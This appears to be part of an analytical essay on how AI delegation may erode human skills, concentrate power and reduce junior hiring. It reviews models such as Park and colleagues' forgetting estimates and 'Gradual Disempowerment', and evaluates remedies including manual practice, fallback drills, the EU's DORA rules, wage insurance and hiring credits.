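Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting from four declines: 17% for the Turkish pupils, 21% for the Polish endoscopists, 30% for people who navigate by satellite and 38% for airline pilots. They fitted one number to each decline, so the model was bound to match the data. The declines are also weak measures of forgetting. The Turkish figure compares pupils with other pupils, not with their own earlier skill. For the pilots, Park and colleagues used the share who failed a task as the share of skill that pilots had lost.

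They then fitted the model to 102 average maths scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used the share of people online as a proxy for delegation. The model fits well with only three parameters, but the scores predate the widespread use of chatbots, and much else changed as internet use spread. None of these data test whether skill collapses at a threshold, because none compare people who used AI of different quality. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

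Their own measure divides AI's scores on four professional tests by those of human experts, and GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on it in March 2023. If the threshold applied to work in general, people would have been past it for more than three years. No obvious collapse has followed, but that doesn't refute the model, because the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts for work in general.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that people add to shared knowledge as they solve their own problems, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. Accurate personal advice from AI gives people less reason to make that effort. In the model, if people cut their effort sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears, and the advice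 becomes useless because people need that knowledge to apply it.

In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off than very accurate AI. The Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), explains that mandatory professional training would prevent a complete collapse and that pooling knowledge well makes such a collapse less likely. Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

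### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from people losing skills to people losing power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and officials or soldiers can refuse an order. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and tend to give citizens less say in how they are governed.

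If AI did most of the work, a government could live off taxes on AI profits and use AI to run its offices and police. People might still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the loss to begin before AI can do the work, because firms and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

They think the obvious remedies could make matters worse. For example, if a state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on AI.

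People's loss of influence could become irreversible because they would also lose their means of resisting. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and automated police won't refuse to break up a protest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people kept formal authority throughout.

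This argument is about a possible future that is far from current conditions. Workers use generative AI for only a small share of their hours, so employers and governments still need people for nearly everything.

### Voters, laws and resistance

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, replies that people will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. Many governments treat pensioners well although most no longer work, which is encouraging. But those countries still depend on other people's work, so we can't infer from this what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, though it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

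Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. Countries with different laws will adopt AI differently, and people organise when a technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. But the screenwriters' strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage, so resistance is most likely to succeed early.

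Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income they earn will go to those owners, who are people. He expects a small group to gain most of the power, but he doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose it. That group could ask its own AI for warnings and would have strong reasons to act on them. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond. His argument is a fairly convincing reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it gives people outside the small group little reassurance.

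Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that the economy, the state and culture will all need people less at the same time. This is his answer to the common claims that the state will fix the economy or that culture will restrain the state.

### Retraining, tutoring and earlier tools

A shortage of experts should raise their pay and encourage more people to train, and the Finnish accountants did relearn their work. But Ide's model shows why higher pay might not be enough. Say a trainee's routine work is worth £40,000 a year to a firm and supervising her costs £15,000, so the firm can pay her up to £25,000. If AI reduces the value of her work to £10,000, she would have to pay the firm £5,000 a year to be trained. The training might be worth that over a whole career, but few beginners can afford it, and banks are reluctant to lend because they can't repossess a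 skill. Governments could pay for the training instead, as many do for doctors, provided there are still enough experts to teach.

AI can also teach, and some of the learning experiments found that people learned more with a well-designed tutor. Such tutoring would weaken the second link in the loop. It would help least where people delegate nearly everything, because they would rarely practise what they learned.

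Past warnings about new tools also give some reason for doubt. Calculators did not make people worse at mathematics in general, and few people miss being able to use logarithm tables. The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring. Park and colleagues cite a study in which people who used it more showed a greater decline in spatial memory over three years. Even so, earlier tools seem at most to have weakened particular skills, without causing a general loss of ability.

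AI could differ from calculators because it does so many kinds of work. Park and colleagues assume that calculators cover 1% of mental tasks and that AI will cover 80% by 2030, but these are rough guesses. When they extended their model to two skills, people who delegated one could use the time to improve the other, until AI became good at both. Kulveit and colleagues add that people with a calculator still had to decide which sum to do, while AI can increasingly decide that too.

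In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) warns that a task can become unnecessary while the practice it gave remains valuable, as with school essays. The three harms make one another worse only if the tool makes mistakes that take an expert to catch. This describes AI much better than calculators, which are so reliable that people rarely need an expert to check them.

### What would show the loop operating or broken

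Firms that cut junior hiring because of AI probably differ from other firms in many ways, so researchers would learn more by following firms that stopped hiring juniors for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a merger, and comparing them with similar firms that kept hiring. All the firms should use the same AI model at the same price.

The loop would be operating if, eight or ten years later, the firms that had stopped hiring had fewer people who could find planted errors without AI, and then handed over more work to the same model than the other firms did. The loss of experts would have to come first, because if delegation rose first, the firms might have lost their experts because they no longer needed them.

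The loop would break if staff at both groups of firms found about the same number of errors, for instance because the remaining juniors learned faster or their firms hired experts from elsewhere. It would also break if the firms with fewer experts found fewer errors but responded by delegating less or training beginners again.

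## Choosing countermeasures and indicators

Employers can take most of the measures against loss of understanding and dependence themselves, but measures against displacement mostly need governments. For example, an accountancy firm that worries about its staff's skills can have them prepare some tax returns by hand next week. It can do less about a shortage of jobs for beginners, because rivals can later hire the juniors it has paid to train.

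### Keeping skills in practice

Aviation has the most developed guidance on working without automation. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA, which regulates US aviation, recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator, and occasionally to fly a whole departure or arrival this way. The captain decides when, considering the weather, the traffic and the state of the crew.

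The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that many standard exercises may not measure pilots' real skill because pilots know them so well, and it recommends adding unexpected ones. Most of this guidance is voluntary, but US rules require airlines to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the failure that brought 15 of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment close to a stall.

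The guidance draws on studies of accidents, which show that the skill matters but not how much practice preserves it. A trial like one done for resuscitation could measure this. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff, mostly nurses, to practise resuscitation every month or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every three, six and twelve months. Resuscitation is a short physical routine, so the right interval for tax or diagnosis may be very different. Until someone runs such a trial for office work, any figure for how much practice people need is a guess, including the 20% of tasks in the simulations described earlier.

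The main drawback of manual practice is the time it takes. Suppose an accountant prepares 500 returns a year, each taking three hours by hand or one hour with a model. Doing 5% of them by hand adds 50 hours a year. If a better model cuts the time per return to 15 minutes, the same amount of practice adds about 69 hours. The added time therefore grows as models improve, though in this example it can never exceed the 75 hours that 25 manual returns take. The firm can limit the extra mistakes in manual returns by having the model check them afterwards.

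An accountant could save time by practising only the parts of her work that matter. The 747 pilots had kept their handling of the controls but struggled with navigation and diagnosis, so she probably gains little from typing figures into a form. She might instead decide how to treat an unusual expense before she sees the model's answer. Beginners need more practice, which AI tutors can help them get by giving hints instead of answers.

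### Making a named person explain the work

A company can also require a named person to explain an AI-written change, without AI's help, before it takes effect. This gives that person a reason to learn how the change works and blocks changes that nobody understands. LLVM, an open-source project that develops tools for building software, has a milder rule that lets contributors use AI but requires them to read what it wrote and be able to answer reviewers' questions about it.

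No trial seems to have tested whether such rules preserve understanding or prevent faults. They could also take a lot of time. At the software company whose engineers were told to double their output, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026. If explaining each one to a colleague took ten minutes, the two would spend almost 15 hours a month between them. Explaining a random tenth would take about an hour and a half, and developers would still have a reason to understand all their changes, since they wouldn't know which ones the company would pick. Changes to critical code could always require an explanation.

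The rule does little if people can satisfy it with a signature or by memorising a summary the model wrote. Reviewers can guard against this by asking the kind of questions suggested earlier for testing maintainers.

### Fallback drills, second providers and notice

Fallback drills, such as the letting agency's monthly day without AI, reduce output somewhat and are useful only if people take them seriously. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that an industry speaker at a March 2026 seminar argued that financial firms need frequent drills that include senior managers and go beyond exercises done for compliance.

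A second provider protects against an outage or a price rise at the first. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the European Central Bank recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. The organisation has to pay to test its work on both models, because they may respond differently to the same instructions. It could continuously send perhaps 5% of its real work to the second model, so that staff learn its weaknesses before they have to rely on it.

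Contracts can require a provider to give notice before it changes or retires a model, so that customers have time to repeat their tests. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, which would be enough for the letting agency that needed three weeks to change models. But notice of retirement doesn't cover changes to a model's behavior while it is still on sale, such as the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5. For that, a customer would need a contract that names the exact version and covers changes to filters. Such a contract could not have prevented the withdrawal of June 2026, because the government's order took effect immediately.

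### What the EU requires of financial firms

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes many of these measures legal duties for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It has applied since January 2025 and covers the information technology these companies use, including what they buy from others.

DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year (Council of the European Union, 2022). The plans must cover important outsourced functions, and all but the smallest firms must practise switching to their backup systems. DORA also requires supervisors to write testing rules that take into account a supplier's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in its home country. The June withdrawal was an example of such a political risk.

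Firms also need to be able to leave providers of services that support critical or important functions. A technical standard under DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, calls for a realistic, documented exit plan that the firm periodically reviews and tests. The plan has to allow for long interruptions, poor service and an unexpected end to the contract.

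DORA also requires contracts for these services to make suppliers report developments that could seriously affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. This may not help much with AI. If the contract guarantees only that a model will be available 99.9% of the time, an update that makes its answers worse doesn't breach it. A bank could address this by adding a minimum score on its own test cases to the contract.

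These duties fall on the financial firms, so they reach AI companies only through contracts. European supervisors can oversee a technology supplier directly only after designating it as critical. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, a supplier must first meet measurable thresholds. Supervisors then consider factors such as the disruption its failure could cause and the importance of the functions it supports.

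In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 suppliers for direct supervision, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future but gave no timetable. Designation would let supervisors request information from these developers, inspect them, issue recommendations and in some circumstances impose penalties. For now, when a bank buys Claude through Amazon, European regulators directly supervise Amazon as the supplier but not Anthropic, which makes the model.

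In July 2026 the supervisors also issued a statement on the technology risks of frontier AI models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) points out that the statement places no new legal obligations on AI providers, although it affects what their financial customers will expect. Britain has a similar system and put Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle under financial oversight from 13 July (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026).

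It is too early to know how well DORA works. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. Almost a third began with failures at third parties, and two thirds caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). The supervisors attribute the limited disruption partly to fast detection and response, but no comparable figures exist for earlier years.

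DORA's continuity rules are also mainly about keeping technology running. A bank that can switch AI models in ten minutes might satisfy them even if none of its staff could assess a loan without one.

### Help for people who lose a job

Retraining has had mixed results. In a trial in 28 parts of the United States, access to government-funded training did not raise people's earnings over 30 months, but more personal help from advisers did (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*). Many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, which makes any benefit from the training harder to detect.

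Training for jobs in a particular industry has done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of these programmes and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. But the programmes selected their applicants carefully and mostly moved low-paid workers into better-paid fields such as information technology. A programmer who has lost her job to AI already worked in one of those fields, where AI may also reduce the number of jobs.

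The best evidence on displaced workers comes from a US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares similar workers who were accepted or rejected partly by luck, because some of the officials who decided on applications were stricter than others. Those who got help, mainly retraining, earned about $50,000 more over ten years. By the end of that period, however, they no longer earned more per year, perhaps because their new skills had also lost value.

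Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a job that pays less than their old one. A US scheme for displaced workers aged 50 and over paid half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would get $5,000 each year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. By the paper's estimate, the scheme paid for itself.

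A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s found a smaller effect, with displaced workers who were offered a similar supplement about four percentage points more likely to find full-time work within six months. Wage insurance works by encouraging people to accept lower pay sooner, so it cushions a loss of earnings without reversing it.

### Help for beginners

The evidence so far points to reduced hiring more than layoffs, so support for junior hiring fits the problem better than wage insurance or retraining. Wage insurance does nothing for a graduate who has never earned a wage, and retraining is of limited use to someone who has just finished a degree.

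Sweden tried this on a large scale from 2007, when it cut the tax that employers pay on young people's wages, eventually by about half. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points. But Egebark and Kaunitz estimated that each extra job cost more than four times as much as directly hiring someone at the average wage, because employers also got the tax cut for young people they would have employed anyway.

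A government could save money by subsidising only additional hires. France did something similar for small firms in 2009, and *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2019) found that employment rose. The credit worked well partly because it was unexpected and temporary, and a permanent one would have cost much more per job. But employers will probably still have a reason to replace juniors with AI after a temporary subsidy ends.

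Apprenticeships deal more directly with the cost of training. The apprentice accepts low pay for a time, the employer commits to teaching her, and the government may cover part of the cost. A trial in Uganda suggests that certificates matter. *Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared six months of training in a firm with six months at a vocational college. Both helped young people find work, but the gains from training in a firm faded, while those from college lasted, probably because graduates could prove their skills to other employers. The trial mostly concerned manual trades in a poor country. Still, an apprentice accountant would probably benefit from an exam taken without AI, which would show other firms what she can do herself.

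### Slower deployment and better reporting

Deploying AI more slowly would give people time to retrain and let firms cut staff through retirement instead of layoffs. A firm that slows down alone may lose business to faster rivals, so a slowdown usually requires a law or an industry-wide agreement. Customers would also wait longer for cheaper or better services.

There is little evidence on how well this works for AI. An older example is the 1960 agreement between US West Coast dockworkers and their employers. Employers could introduce machinery freely, but they paid about $5 million a year into a fund for the workers and promised not to lay off registered dockworkers. This protected people who already had jobs but not those the ports would otherwise have hired later. A similar promise about AI could leave today's graduates no better off.

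Governments can also require companies to report job losses. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, proposed in the US Senate in November 2025, would make large companies report layoffs due to AI and positions they leave unfilled because of it. Data on unfilled positions would be especially useful because existing counts miss them. But companies may not answer candidly. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. Almost a year later, no company had answered yes, according to press reports.

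### Indicators to watch

An assessor should start measuring before a new model arrives. The most current source on jobs is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's free dashboard, which updates the payroll figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of young workers. The US Census Bureau's records of hires appear later but cover nearly all private employers. The warning signs in the table are suggestions, not established limits.

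| Measure | Where to get it | How often | Cause for concern | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted performance on new tasks | Own tests of randomly chosen staff | Twice a year | Scores fall in two tests running | Staff may know the exercises |
| Share of planted errors that staff catch with AI | Own checks | Monthly | Share falls after a model upgrade | Planted errors may be too common or too obvious |
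| Time to recover from an outage | Drills and real outages | At least yearly | Longer than the work can wait | A second model can hide the loss of manual skill |
| Major technology incidents at EU financial firms | European supervisors' report | Yearly | Third parties cause a growing share | Covers all technology, not only AI |
| Employment at ages 22–25, by AI exposure | Stanford dashboard | Monthly | Gap keeps widening or spreads to older workers | Shows correlation in a sample of firms |
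| Hires of young people, by industry | US Census Bureau | Quarterly, with a delay | Hires fall in exposed industries only | Doesn't identify occupations |

The Stanford dashboard shows how easy it is to misread a good indicator. In the July 2026 release, the gap in employment between women aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations had widened by 1.8 percentage points in a year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For young men it had widened by 4.2 points, compared with an average of 5.2. Someone who looked only at the most exposed fifth could conclude that AI's effect on young women was speeding up, because their employment there had fallen by 5.4%, compared with an average of 4.5% a year. But their employment in the least exposed fifth had also fallen, by 3.6%, after growing by an average of 1.3% a year.

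Young people's employment in exposed jobs was falling faster while the gap was growing more slowly, which suggests that something besides AI was also reducing their employment. The least exposed fifth accounted for only 6.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, so its figures may vary a lot by chance. The sample also changes slightly each month, because it includes only firms with five years of records.

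### Passing the drill while the skill disappears

Suppose an insurer has 20 claims handlers, 12 of whom can assess a claim without AI, and it needs three such people to handle a day's urgent claims. Every year it runs a drill in which it switches the AI off for a day and the three best assessors handle those claims. After five years, only those three can still assess claims without AI. The insurer has passed every drill with the same recovery time, but it will fail the next one if any of the three leaves.

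The insurer could have noticed this by testing five randomly chosen handlers each year. On average, three of the five would have passed at the start and fewer than one by the end. The insurer should also record how many people took part in each drill and how many of them are close to retirement.

Governments can make a similar mistake with employment programmes. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a French trial of job-search help for young, educated unemployed people. The researchers varied the share of job seekers who were offered help in each area. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but partly because they got jobs that other job seekers would otherwise have had. The gains also did not last. A government that looked only at the participants would have thought the programme a success.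 The government has to count everyone in the area looking for a first job to find out whether a programme creates jobs for beginners or only changes who gets them.
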